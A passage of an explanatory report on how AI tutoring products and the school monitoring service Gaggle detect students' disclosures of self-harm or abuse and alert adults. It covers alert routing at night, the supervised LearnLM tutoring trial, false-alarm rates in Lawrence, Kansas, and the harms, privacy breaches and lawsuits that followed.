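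Kira Learning's classroom tutor avoids this omission. Its undated help page, *AI Companion*, lists as alert triggers a student saying that someone is hurting them and plans to hurt themselves or others. The class teacher then learns who the student is and what they typed. Kira also reminds American teachers that in many states they are mandated reporters, whom the law requires to report suspected abuse. An alert can create that duty for a teacher who otherwise had no reason to suspect abuse, so a product that sends such alerts should explain it.

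Existing categories also partly cover the other omitted topics. MagicSchool flags slurs and dehumanizing language, but a student can politely praise an extremist group without using either. A student who asks what happens to someone caught with a knife at school wants legal information, but MagicSchool's category for illegal content includes references to weapons and might report him to his teacher. A student who asks whether a lump could be cancer fits no category unless he also expresses distress. That question may not need an alert, but a supplier should decide deliberately whether it does.

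### Answer, block or ban

In MagicSchool, the district's settings determine what a student sees while an adult is being alerted. For each category, the district must choose either "Flag Only" or "Block Student Message". With "Flag Only", the software marks the message for review and the chatbot answers, possibly with sources of help. With "Block Student Message", the student sees text that the district wrote for blocked messages and can then continue the conversation.

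There is a reasonable argument for blocking when a student is thinking about self-harm. The district can ensure that the student sees a crisis number and the name of a counselor at their own school, without relying on a language model to answer well. But the same text appears whatever the student wrote. A student who mentions going through a hard time last year would also get the crisis number, and may conclude that the reply had nothing to do with what they wrote. It would probably work best to block messages that suggest imminent risk, show a carefully written message instead, and let the chatbot answer the milder categories. Using one stern message about misuse for every category would be the worst option.

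MagicSchool calls these alternatives, so a blocked message may not appear among the flags that staff review. But elsewhere on the same page it says the software responds according to the district's choice and "sends an alert if configured", so the alert presumably goes out either way. This is worth checking with a test message before a district blocks anything to do with self-harm.

SchoolAI replies with empathy and encourages the student to talk to a trusted adult, according to Roberts. The teacher can also pause the chat to deal with the student in person, which makes sense in a classroom. MagicSchool teachers can lock or pause the room, or remove the student from the chat. A student who has just mentioned self-harm would feel thrown out if the teacher removed them without saying anything.

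Khan Academy's explanation to students is the coldest of the three. It tells them that a flag means they may have broken the community guidelines, and it offers a rule of thumb: if something wouldn't be appropriate to say aloud in a classroom, it probably isn't appropriate on Khan Academy. References to self-harm are on the list below that rule. The rule makes sense for swearing. For self-harm it tells the student to keep quiet, which is the last thing a school should want. Khan Academy is more open than most about monitoring, though. Every child with access receives a clear notice that parents, and where relevant teachers and administrators, can see the chats, according to Khan Academy's *What safety features does Khanmigo have?*

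None of the three describes telling students, at the moment it happens, that an adult has been alerted.

Mathspace, an online mathematics program, goes further than blocking messages and can ban students from the chat. Its undated post *MiloAI just got safer* describes three risk levels for messages to its AI tutor, Milo. A separate "Mathspace Robot" disciplines students so that Milo can stay friendly. Rude language gets a gentle warning. Sexual content or a request for instructions for violence gets a warning and a one-hour ban, then a 12-hour ban for the second offense. The third offense brings a permanent ban unless the teacher overturns it. If the teacher does, another such message within 30 days restores the permanent ban. After 30 days, the record resets.

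Clear self-harm intent counts as high risk. The robot ends the chat, and Milo shows a message encouraging the student to contact a trusted adult or a helpline. A ban takes effect immediately and lasts until the teacher asks for its removal. The teacher gets an email with a link to the transcript.

Ending the chat guarantees that the chatbot won't say something harmful later in the conversation. Linking the alert to the ban also ensures that an adult hears about it when a student permanently loses access. But a student who admits to wanting to hurt himself receives the same penalty as one who has sent three sexual messages. He also loses his mathematics help, possibly the night before a test. Mathspace says it wants to handle these situations with care and without judgment. It could do that by ending the conversation without calling it a ban and reopening the tutor for schoolwork the next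 day. Students talk to each other, so one such ban would be enough to teach a class not to tell the tutor about thoughts of self-harm.

Mathspace describes emails to the teacher only for permanent bans, not for the lower levels. If the software mistook a disclosure of sexual abuse for sexual content, the student could get a warning and an hour's ban, and no adult would be told.

### A message at 9 p.m.

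Suppose a fifteen-year-old is at home at 9 p.m. on a Tuesday with no assignment open. She types, "I keep thinking about hurting myself." Assume the software flags this immediately, as all three products should.

In MagicSchool, she can type it only if a teacher has left a room open. The teacher gets an alert inside MagicSchool but won't see it until morning unless they log in that evening. If administrators have switched on emails for self-harm, MagicSchool also emails the recipients for the district, her school or both. It sends these emails outside business hours but doesn't promise that anyone is reading them, so they may also go unread until morning. Using a shared team address makes it slightly more likely that someone will see the email that night. If administrators haven't set up any recipients, the alert appears only on the teacher's dashboard.

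In the interview published by Anthropic, O'Keefe mentions two ways a school can handle evenings. It can pause its rooms after classes, so the student can't send the message at all. Or it can use another company whose staff review flagged messages after hours, so someone could read hers that night.

In SchoolAI, whether an alert is sent depends first on whether the chat is open. Districts that the company calls Scale partners can set availability windows for Sidekick, for example from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. With that setting, the student finds the chat closed at 9 p.m. The company wants to avoid unattended alerts outside monitored hours, and the window achieves this because she can't send a message that would trigger one. But she still has the same thoughts, and she may tell a parent, go to sleep, or open ChatGPT, where her school won't see what she writes. A closed chat should at least display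 a crisis number, and SchoolAI doesn't mention one.

If a student is using a Space that her teacher left open at night, the alert appears on the teacher's dashboard and the teacher gets an email, but both can go unread until morning. So can emails to any counselor or administrator whom the district has added for well-being alerts, unless one of them is on call. When a student uses Sidekick outside a Space, it is less clear who gets an email by default, because SchoolAI describes the automatic email as going to the teacher who launched the Space. A district that leaves Sidekick open at night and has not set up routing should find out who would get the email before a student triggers an alert.

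Khanmigo has the strangest result. If she has it through her school district, the alert goes to the primary teachers of all her district-synced classes, which could be six people, because she isn't working on an assignment. They can't tell from the email's format that it is more serious than the last one about swearing. Each may leave it until morning and then assume that one of the others has dealt with it. A co-teacher gets no alert, even one who knows her well. An administrator gets an email only if the district has put that person on the list and her message scores high enough, and may also leave it until morning.

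Her parents may be in the next room, but Khan Academy doesn't notify them when she has access through the district, even if they have connected their account to hers. They can see the flagged message in her chat history if they think to look. If the family had bought Khanmigo themselves, the email would have gone to a parent instead of the teachers. A parent at home could have been with her by ten past nine, though they might also have missed the email until morning.

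The risk of alerting an abusive parent is a good reason to let the school decide whether parents receive alerts, or to leave parents out when the message concerns someone at home. It doesn't justify leaving parents out of every alert on a school account, particularly when the school is closed.

All three products already send alert emails promptly, so sending them faster wouldn't help. Playlab, a platform on which schools build their own AI apps, collects most flags into a digest every 72 hours but always sends self-harm alerts in real time. Separating urgent alerts from the rest is sensible, but an email sent at 9 p.m. can still sit unread. Human review can also add a delay. Sown to Grow, a product in which students write reflections, sends automatic alerts immediately, but alerts that a person reviews go out the next business morning if the student wrote outside school hours, according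 to its *How the Alerts System Works*.

Unless the district pays someone to monitor alerts in the evening, the only response a student can count on at 9 p.m. is the reply on her screen. The suppliers say much less about this reply than about their dashboards.

### What the reader of an alert can see

An adult who opens an alert usually gets enough information to judge it. SchoolAI's notification includes a timestamp and a direct link to the conversation, according to SchoolAI's *Your district's AI strategy, managed from one place*. Its report for administrators also summarizes what the software flagged and why. England's standards don't specify what an alert should contain, and a link to the whole conversation is a good choice.

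Khanmigo's emails also link to the full chat, but Khan Academy lets only the student's assigned teacher, the parent or guardian, and the administrators on the district's list open it. This keeps other staff from reading the chat out of curiosity, but a counselor who isn't on the list may also be unable to open it when a teacher forwards the email. A district can prevent this by adding counselors who have administrator accounts to the list. Otherwise, the teacher will have to show them the conversation.

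Flagged images are harder to assess because Khan Academy doesn't store the images that students upload. An adult gets an AI-written description instead. If a student uploads a photograph of an injury, a counselor will have to decide how worried to be based on that description.

MagicSchool and SchoolAI leave the response to an alert to the school's own procedures. That is reasonable, because a supplier doesn't know who is on duty in a particular building, but a school that buys either product still needs its own plan. The counseling chatbot Alongside, used in Florida schools, connects its alerts more closely to a counselor's work.

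### No test and no alert counts

No independent test appears to have examined whether any of these three products detects a student's disclosure and gets it to the right adult. None of the three suppliers seems to have published how many alerts its product sends, how many turn out to be real or how many concerns it misses, even though these products check millions of messages from children. Gaggle's monitoring system in Lawrence, Kansas, is an example of what such figures can reveal.

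The nearest thing to a count comes from Securly, whose monitoring software flagged 47,429 student prompts to AI products for possible self-harm, violence or bullying between 1 December 2025 and 17 April 2026. ChatGPT received 35,934 of them and Gemini 10,227. Only 420 went to a group of other tools that includes MagicSchool and SchoolAI, but also Microsoft's Copilot and Google's NotebookLM.

Those 420 flags came from a group of tools with 105,103 chats, a rate of about 4 per 1,000 chats, compared with about 43 per 1,000 for ChatGPT. These figures can't establish whether students confide in ChatGPT and do their schoolwork in the school's own products, because Securly counted flags only in districts that use its wellness monitoring and seems to have counted chats in a larger group of districts. It also doesn't report how many flags were false alarms. Since the flags came from Securly's software,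 they don't measure how well MagicSchool's or SchoolAI's own alerts work.

In an outside review, Common Sense Media (2025) assessed Khanmigo's and MagicSchool's assistants for teachers and judged that such tools pose moderate risks without proper training and oversight. Teachers use these assistants to plan lessons, so the result has little bearing on alerts about students. Another outside review, KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use*, graded 1,144 conversations with 11 AI apps popular among children and failed 47% of them, but such grades don't show whether an alert email reached a counselor.

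The study by Riahi and colleagues suggests that schools shouldn't rely on teachers' instructions to a chatbot to catch messages about self-harm. When teachers wrote rules for their own chatbots, eight of the 27 chatbots didn't follow them well enough to pass. Those rules mostly concerned teaching, such as not giving away answers, but "if a student mentions self-harm, tell them to see Ms. Ortiz" is the same kind of instruction and may fail just as often. The flag should come from separate software that checks every message, regardless of what the teacher wrote.

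## The LearnLM trial: a human approves every message

Khanmigo, MagicSchool and SchoolAI alert an adult after a student has typed something worrying. A supplier can instead have a person check every reply before the student sees it. That person reads the conversation as it happens, so they can notice a disclosure even if software doesn't flag it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the British company Eedi, describes a classroom trial of this arrangement.

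Eedi runs a mathematics platform that hundreds of UK secondary schools use in lessons. LearnLM was a Google language model tuned for teaching, and Google has since built its teaching abilities into Gemini. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a pre-written hint after a wrong answer and 74 a live text chat.

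When one of the 74 students got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform notified a pool of 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, who were on call during lessons. One of them opened a chat, and the platform randomly assigned either the tutor alone or LearnLM to draft the messages. The tutor could send, edit or replace each LearnLM draft, and had to be satisfied with every message before sending it. Students knew that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of chat.

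### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4% of them unedited, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. Tutors made 44.3% of their edits to change the pacing. LearnLM often kept prompting students to explain an answer they had already got right, so the tutor let them go back to the lesson. Another 33.6% of the edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone.

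The tutors found no harmful content and five factual errors. One draft contained a stray phrase in Chinese, and another misstated the answer the student had chosen. The tutors corrected all five errors before sending the messages. In a commentary on the trial, No More Marking called the error rate extremely impressive but noted that the researchers did not report one for the human tutors.

Students got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time (95% credible interval 61.1% to 71.2%) after a chat with supervised LearnLM, 60.7% (55.8% to 65.4%) after a chat with a human tutor alone, and 56.2% (54.2% to 58.2%) after a written hint. The advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so LearnLM may have been no better.

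The pacing edits are mildly encouraging for safeguarding. Tutors could tell from a few typed words that a student was fed up, and they overrode the software. Someone who notices that a student is frustrated has a decent chance of noticing when one is frightened. However, the tutors had plenty of practice with impatient students, while a disclosure might come up only once in several months.

### How much zero harmful messages can prove

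Finding no harmful messages among 3,617 does not mean that LearnLM never writes one. Suppose each draft has the same small probability *p* of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in 3,617 drafts is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,617 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^3,617 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,617 ≈ 0.083%, or about one in 1,200.

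Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, which makes the bound for any large number of clean trials about 3 divided by that number. LearnLM's true rate could be far below one in 1,200. But at one in 1,200, a tutor that wrote a million messages a month would draft about 830 harmful ones, and without a supervisor students would read them.

Messages in the same chat are not independent, because a conversation that has gone wrong is likely to produce several bad drafts in a row. Counting chats is therefore more cautious than counting messages. The analysis of learning includes 467 supervised chats, and under the same rule, up to about one chat in 156 could contain a harmful draft. For the 74 students assigned to tutoring, the upper limit is about one student in 25 encountering such a draft.

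The calculation also assumes that the audit caught everything. After the trial, tutors and researchers reviewed only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. Tutors had checked the other 2,691 during the chat, but nobody checked them again, so any harmful draft that a tutor approved by mistake would have gone uncounted. A tutor is unlikely to have approved anything shocking, but could much more easily have approved a cheerful reply to a miserable student. The five factual errors are a minimum for the same reason.

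Even a perfect audit of the drafts would not show whether a tutor would notice a student's disclosure. The researchers do not report how many students made one, and there may have been none. Students used Eedi for about an hour a week. They could ask for a tutor themselves, but the chats in the learning analysis all began with a wrong answer in mathematics.

Eedi's newsletter for teachers, *AI in Education #7*, claims "zero safeguarding issues" in over 3,000 conversations. The 3,617 items reviewed were messages from several hundred conversations, and the reviewers were looking for harmful content in the drafts. A head teacher could easily conclude that the researchers had also looked for disclosures.

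### A disclosure in a supervised chat

Suppose the student who is stuck on equations tells LearnLM that they don't want to be here any more. Eedi instructed the model to acknowledge the concerns of a student who is unsure or off-topic, perhaps try simple questions to get them back on track, and let students go if they ask to leave. LearnLM might therefore draft, "No problem, shall I return you to the lesson?" That reply suits a bored student, and a busy tutor could quickly approve it.

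The instructions give "I don't care" as an example of rudeness and supply replies that ask the student to remember their manners. Teenagers say this to be rude, but also when they are depressed. In the sample replies for continued rudeness, the tutor says they will tell the student's teacher. Neither the instructions nor the appendices contain a procedure for disclosures, such as a student reporting abuse. The tutors were qualified teachers and probably knew what to do, and Eedi may have a separate company policy.

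Third Space Learning, another British supplier of an AI mathematics tutor, has written such procedures down. Its *Safeguarding Policy and Procedures* (2026) names a safeguarding officer and a deputy, and has separate procedures for a child in immediate danger and for a child who may be at risk of abuse, including one who discloses it directly. It also sets out the responsibilities of the staff who design and train the tutor, Skye.

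Approving, editing or replacing a draft changes only what the student reads, so a supervising tutor also needs a procedure for alerting the school. The tutor works remotely and may not know who the school's safeguarding lead is. A supplier should give the tutor a separate button that sends the conversation to both the classroom teacher and the safeguarding lead.

The tutor also has to notice the disclosure. A tutor who approves three in four drafts unchanged may start approving out of habit. With several chats open, the tutor may read LearnLM's draft more closely than the student's message, and a sensible draft can make an alarming message look ordinary. But a tutor may also remember a student from an earlier session and notice a change. LearnLM had no information about past sessions, so its drafts couldn't greet a returning student, which one tutor said she missed.

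Researchers could test tutors' attention with little extra work. After the trial, six of Eedi's tutors played students while six others supervised LearnLM or tutored alone, to find out how many chats each tutor could handle. If some of the players had typed an invented disclosure, the researchers could have measured how often the supervisor noticed it and how long that took. Suppliers of alert systems could use the same test.

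### Forwarding only what the software cannot answer

In an older design, the software answers questions itself and sends a person only those it cannot answer confidently. Lindsay Page and Hunter Gehlbach oversaw a randomized trial of this design at Georgia State University in 2016. The trial included more than 7,000 newly admitted students, half of whom got Pounce, a text-message chatbot made by AdmitHub. Pounce reminded students about financial aid forms, transcripts and other tasks over the summer, when some who have accepted a place drop out before they arrive. Among students who had already committed to the university, those with Pounce were 3.3 percentage points more likely to enroll.

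Admissions counselors first gave Pounce answers to about 250 common questions. When a student asked something it could not answer, Pounce emailed the question to a counselor, whose reply went back to the student as a text. AdmitHub's staff then added the reply to Pounce's store of answers, which grew to more than a thousand.

Fewer than 1% of roughly 50,000 student messages needed university staff's attention, according to Campus Technology's *Using AI Chatbots to Freeze 'Summer Melt' in Higher Ed* (2017). Pounce or AdmitHub's staff handled the rest, so the figure leaves out some human work. Because each student sent many messages, about 13.5% of students sent at least one that went to university staff.

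The university later made the chatbot a standard way of contacting new students. Researchers there then tested chatbots that helped current students with registration holds and financial aid, and another that supported large undergraduate courses. The course chatbot did not use generative AI either.

A chatbot as narrow as Pounce has an accidental advantage when students disclose something sensitive. Its stored answers cover topics like loans and transcripts, so a message about a violent stepfather would match none of them and would probably go to a counselor. But the chatbot can also match a message to the wrong answer, and might send the housing deposit deadline to a student who texts that she has nowhere to live.

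A modern language model can write a fluent reply to almost anything, so it would rarely forward a message for lack of an answer. Its confidence in its reply to the student with the equations could be high, and no person would see the exchange. Low confidence is a sensible reason to forward a mathematics problem that the tutor keeps getting wrong. But a disclosure needs a person even when the software can reply well, so a supplier has to build a separate trigger for disclosures.

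Reusing counselors' replies would also be a mistake for disclosures, although it saves time when another student asks about the same tuition deadline. If a counselor wrote a thoughtful reply to the first student who mentioned abuse, the system might automatically send the same words to the next one, and the counselor would not know about the second student.

### How much staff time each design needs

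In the role-play, tutors working alone averaged 2.3 chats at once and 35.4 an hour. With LearnLM drafting, they averaged 3.5 at once and 41.2 an hour. This reduced the tutor's time per chat by about 14 seconds, from about 1.7 minutes to 1.5. The estimated cost per chat, which was nearly all wages, fell from £0.997 to £0.861.

In this test, which the researchers call informal, the players opened a new chat every minute until the tutor pressed a "HELP" button or left somebody waiting for more than a minute. The average of 3.5 chats is therefore the point at which tutors stopped coping, when they would also be least likely to notice one odd sentence. A supplier that cared about disclosures would give each tutor fewer chats and lose some or all of the 14 seconds.

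Supervised chats also lasted longer, at 5.1 minutes compared with 3.9. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, said the same of the trial itself in Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer 'Reliable' Instruction, Study Finds* (2026). A typical chat has about eight turns, so five minutes allows one turn roughly every 40 seconds, which seems tolerable for a student waiting for a reply.

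For 1,000 chats with eight student messages each, tutors would spend about 24 hours approving every reply. If software forwarded only 1% of the messages to a person, who spent three minutes on each, the total would be 4 hours, plus any time the supplier's own staff spent. Alerts sent afterwards would take about as long at the 1.1% rate in SchoolAI's example. The three minutes are an assumption and the rates come from very different settings, but approving every reply clearly takes several times as much staff time as either alternative.

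With the extra 20 hours, a person sees every message, but only while that person is on duty. If 100 students were chatting at 9 p.m., a supplier would need about 29 tutors, each handling 3.5 chats. Approval makes most sense where a school already pays for live tutors, because they would be reading the messages anyway. It would be an expensive way to add safeguarding to an AI tutor that otherwise runs without staff.

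Eedi's newsletter describes a future in which a person no longer checks every message. The AI would run independently, and the software would alert a human moderator when a conversation goes off track. This would save most of the moderators' time, but software would again decide which messages a person sees. To alert a moderator to a disclosure, the software would have to count it as "off track" even when the student mentions it halfway through a correct answer.

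A human still reviews every AI message in the second trial, which began in April 2026 with 1,525 students in ten schools, according to Eedi's *Launched*. In the trial's registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), Eedi Labs planned to give 750 students a supervised AI tutor. The registration lists outcomes such as mathematics scores, motivation and tutors' experience, but none about disclosures. Recording how many students made a disclosure, and how soon the tutor contacted the school, would have taken little effort. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but does not appear to have published them by early October.

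Another Eedi trial, *Bridging the Gap*, started in September 2026 with low-income middle school students. The AI tutor starts a dialogue after a wrong answer, and a live human tutor joins when a student asks for help. A student who wants to tell a person something can therefore reach one, but only by asking for help.

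## Gaggle in Lawrence, Kansas: how many alerts are false

Gaggle Safety Management, an American company, monitors students' school accounts for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence, and alerts the school. In the LearnLM trial, a tutor read every message before the student saw it, but people at Gaggle read only what software has flagged, which lets the company cover about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 school districts. School district staff in Lawrence, Kansas, recorded their assessments of Gaggle's alerts, so the district has a count of how many were false. The suppliers of classroom AI tutors don't seem to have published a similar count.

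### What Gaggle scans and who checks the flags

Gaggle can scan the emails, documents, web links and calendar entries in a student's Google or Microsoft account, according to The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025). It works around the clock on school laptops and tablets, and on a student's own device whenever they log in to their school account.

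AP News' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (2025), an investigation with The Seattle Times, describes how Gaggle handles a flag. The software sends a screenshot to a human reviewer, and if the reviewer agrees that the issue might be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. When a student seems to be in imminent danger, Gaggle calls school officials directly. In rare cases when nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student.

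In January 2026, Gaggle announced a service called AfterHours for times when schools are closed. If a student appears to be in immediate danger, Gaggle's crisis counselors contact a parent, and the school hears about it the next school day. This could have helped the student who wrote at 9 p.m. about hurting herself, but a call home could endanger a student who wrote about a violent father.

Unlike Gaggle, which scans mail addressed to somebody else, an AI tutor can ask the student what they meant. It can also see the assignment, which MagicSchool's software uses to separate schoolwork from personal statements. However, Gaggle covers diaries and emails to friends, where students probably write about serious matters more often than to a mathematics tutor. The base rate of serious messages may therefore be lower for a tutor, which would make false alarms harder to avoid.

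### Two-thirds of the alerts in Lawrence were nonissues

Lawrence began using Gaggle in November 2023, and over the next ten months Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reported the Associated Press's analysis of the district's records. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the incidents to be nonissues, so Gaggle's precision was a little over one-third. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

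Even this figure probably makes Gaggle look more accurate than it was, because the 400 or so other incidents include some in which a teacher only questioned students or reprimanded them for their choice of words. The district reported 18 incidents to the police. School officials say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If "dozens" means 60, and all of them fell within those ten months, about 5% of the alerts concerned an imminent threat. But some of the nonissues may have been real, since a student in trouble may deny it when an administrator asks.

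Some of the false alerts are hard to understand. Staff questioned a student who had written "I wanted to kill" about a fly in an email to her grandmother. Administrators questioned another who wrote that they were "gonna die" because they had run a fitness test in Crocs. Gaggle says that trained safety professionals remove false positives before a school hears of them, and anybody who read the whole email about the fly should have removed that alert. Perhaps the screenshot showed too little of it. Reviewers also have a good reason to forward anything doubtful, because the school would blame Gaggle if a reviewer dismissed a warning and the student then died by suicide, while a false alarm mostly takes up the school's time.

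The homework figure matters most for AI tutors because nearly everything students type to a tutor is schoolwork. One Lawrence student, Natasha Torkzaban, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

Lawrence's staff also had to act on alerts they couldn't check. Gaggle deleted photographs from students' accounts as suspected nudity, and administrators called in the student photographers to explain. The administrators couldn't see the deleted images, according to a news report quoted by EFF, a digital rights group. One student worked out from her own copies that the flagged picture was a portrait of two girls in tank tops. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

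None of these records can show how many real concerns Gaggle missed.

### Why accurate software can still be wrong most of the time

Invented numbers show how rare concerns lead to low precision. Suppose students write one million messages, of which 50 contain a real concern. The software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%:

- Real concerns flagged = 50 × 0.90 = 45
- Harmless messages flagged = 999,950 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
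- Precision = 45 ÷ (45 + 1,000) ≈ 4%

The software wrongly flags only one harmless message in a thousand, but a counselor would open about 23 alerts to find one real concern. If a tutor had only 10 real concerns per million messages, the same software would raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so less than 1% of its alerts would be real concerns.

To match the precision of one-third in Lawrence, the system can raise at most 90 false alerts alongside the 45 true ones. That is 0.009% of the 999,950 harmless messages, so the specificity has to be about 99.991%. The supplier would have to cut false alerts by a factor of 11 without missing any more real concerns.

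If the supplier raised the threshold instead, the number of extra missed concerns would depend on how well the software's scores separate the two kinds of message. As a simple model, let the scores for harmless messages and for real concerns each follow a bell curve of the same width. Software with the sensitivity and specificity above has the centers of its two curves about 4.37 standard deviations apart (3.09 + 1.28). Moving the threshold up then gives these results:

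| Threshold | Real concerns flagged | Real concerns missed | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 5 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Higher | 36 | 14 | 72 | 33% |
| Higher still | 32 | 18 | 32 | 50% |

Raising precision to one-third this way nearly triples the number of missed concerns, from 5 to 14. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, so the actual increase will differ.

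Human review looks like a much better way to improve precision. If reviewers discarded 910 of the 1,000 false flags and kept all 45 true ones, a third of the flags reaching the school would be true, and no additional concerns would be missed. Reading all 1,045 flags at a minute each would take about 17 hours, while approving every reply, as in the LearnLM trial, would take about 3,000 hours for a million student messages. Real reviewers would make some mistakes, but the supplier could spend ten minutes on each doubtful flag and still save most of those 3,000 hours.

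The alerts in Lawrence had presumably passed Gaggle's reviewers. If so, the software's own flags were probably wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

### One student in ten in Vancouver, Washington

In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students in the year to October 2024, roughly one in ten of those enrolled. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four, perhaps because students there write more fiction. The principal called in one student, Bryn Foster, over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

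A very low error rate can reach this many students because each of them writes so much. If a student types 5,000 messages, searches and documents a year, and the system wrongly alerts the school to one in 50,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is:

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^5,000 ≈ 9.5%

Vancouver didn't release a false-alarm rate. AP News reports that the software flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. According to AP, many of the alerts were serious, but many others were false, including one for a student's essay about the importance of consent.

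A counselor in the district reported receiving three or four alerts a month, a manageable number. This suggests that a district can handle many alerts without overwhelming anyone if it spreads them among enough people. The district contacts parents immediately in about half the cases.

### Arrests and psychiatric examinations

The most serious harm comes from what adults do after an alert. In August 2023, a 13-year-old at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school account. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied that they would kill all the Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and officers arrested her that morning. Her mother says she was interrogated, strip-searched and kept in a jail cell overnight. The family's lawsuit says her parents couldn't speak to her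 until the next day. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

Flagging a message about killing people seems reasonable, but the teasing just before it showed that it was a stupid joke, and someone should have read that part before calling the police. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, told Lurye that the school hadn't used the product as intended and that he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment". The school may have felt it had to call, because a 2023 Tennessee law requires any threat of mass violence against a school to be reported to the police immediately. In a state with such a law, a supplier needs to remove jokes before alerts reach staff, who may otherwise feel bound to report them.

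Over four years, Gaggle sent nearly 500 alerts to the safety program of the school district in Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students. The alerts led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalization, or about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation of people who pose a risk to themselves or others. Lawrence had more than twice as many alerts in ten months, so Polk's safety program probably received only the more serious alerts.

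An involuntary examination may be the right response to a student who has a suicide plan and pills in a drawer. In Lurye's account, officers didn't say how many of the 72 students needed one. Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, said a very high number of children remember the experience as traumatic and damaging. That seems a good reason for a counselor to talk to the student first unless the danger is immediate.

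Both cases are relevant to AI tutors, because police would respond to an alert the same way whichever program sent it. A tutor could at least ask the student a follow-up question, such as "Do you mean that?", and include the answer in its alert. That might have kept the girl in Tennessee from spending a night in jail.

### Private writing in unprotected files

The alerts can also expose students. When reporters from The Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the Vancouver district what kinds of content Gaggle flagged, it accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. These were screenshots that Gaggle had saved with each alert, and they had no password, so anyone with a link could read what students had written about suicide, eating disorders and abuse. Claire Bryan, one of the reporters, said in KNKX's *WA school districts monitoring thousands of students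 24/7* (2025) that failing to remove students' names broke federal privacy law. The district apologized.

Gaggle now requires a login to view a screenshot, but only after 72 hours. Gaggle says emergency contacts often open alerts on their phones late at night and must be able to respond quickly. That is a reasonable argument for skipping the login in the first hour or two, but by the third day, a contact who hasn't opened the link has already missed the emergency. It would be better for contacts to sign in on their phones in advance, so that the link opens immediately and only for them.

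A tutor's alert needs at least as much protection, especially if it links to the whole conversation. The school also has to limit which staff can read it. In the Vancouver screenshots, at least six students had written about being gay or transgender or struggling with their gender, which potentially outed them to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. Another Durham student confided something in an assignment that a teacher had promised to keep confidential, and Gaggle alerted school officials. The teacher didn't know the school was trying out the software. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023, although most staff had said in surveys that it was helpful.

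A tutor could tell the counselor that a student is thinking about suicide without telling the family why. This means separating what the counselor passes on to the family from the rest of what the counselor reads.

### What students stop writing

Students in Lawrence ask each other, "Will this get Gaggled?" In Owasso, Oklahoma, Zoe Reiland stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. The counselor in Vancouver called Gaggle good for catching suicide and self-harm, but said students find a workaround once they know it is flagging them. False alarms can therefore lower sensitivity as well as precision, because a student called to the office over a fly will be more careful next time, even when something is wrong.

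Some students use monitoring to reach an adult. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who was possibly a victim of trafficking knew that staff could read what she typed on a monitored computer, and used it to tell them. Susan Enfield, the former superintendent, called it the student's way of asking for help. The student could do this because she knew about the monitoring, which is a good argument for telling students plainly, on the tutor's own screen, that certain messages will reach a named adult.

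### The students' lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025. They argue that the district violates their constitutional rights to free speech and to protection from unreasonable searches by searching and seizing all students' files without suspecting anyone. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025) quotes their allegation that when a student writes to a teacher, counselor or parent for help with their mental health, Gaggle frequently intercepts the message before it arrives. If that is true, the software has sometimes prevented the conversations it was supposed to start. A tutor could do the same if it blocks a student's message and no adult gets an alert.

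In April 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil let the free speech and search claims against the district continue. She removed the school board and two administrators from the case and dismissed claims by students who had already graduated, as The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports. By then, the district had replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a board vote or an announcement. The district argued that the change should end the lawsuit, but the judge disagreed because it was still monitoring students in much the same way.

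The judge also found that the district had broken the state's open records law when student journalists asked about the switch. In June she ruled that the district had not acted in good faith, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026). She later ordered it to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees. The main case was still going on as of 30 September, according to Schneider's *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (2026). The jury trial is due to start on 4 January 2027.

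The outcome may not apply directly to AI tutors, because students choose to type messages to a tutor, while Gaggle searches emails and artwork that they made for other people. But if a school required students to use a tutor for homework and alerted administrators to what they told it, the school would have a weaker claim that students had a choice.

### Has anyone shown that the alerts save lives?

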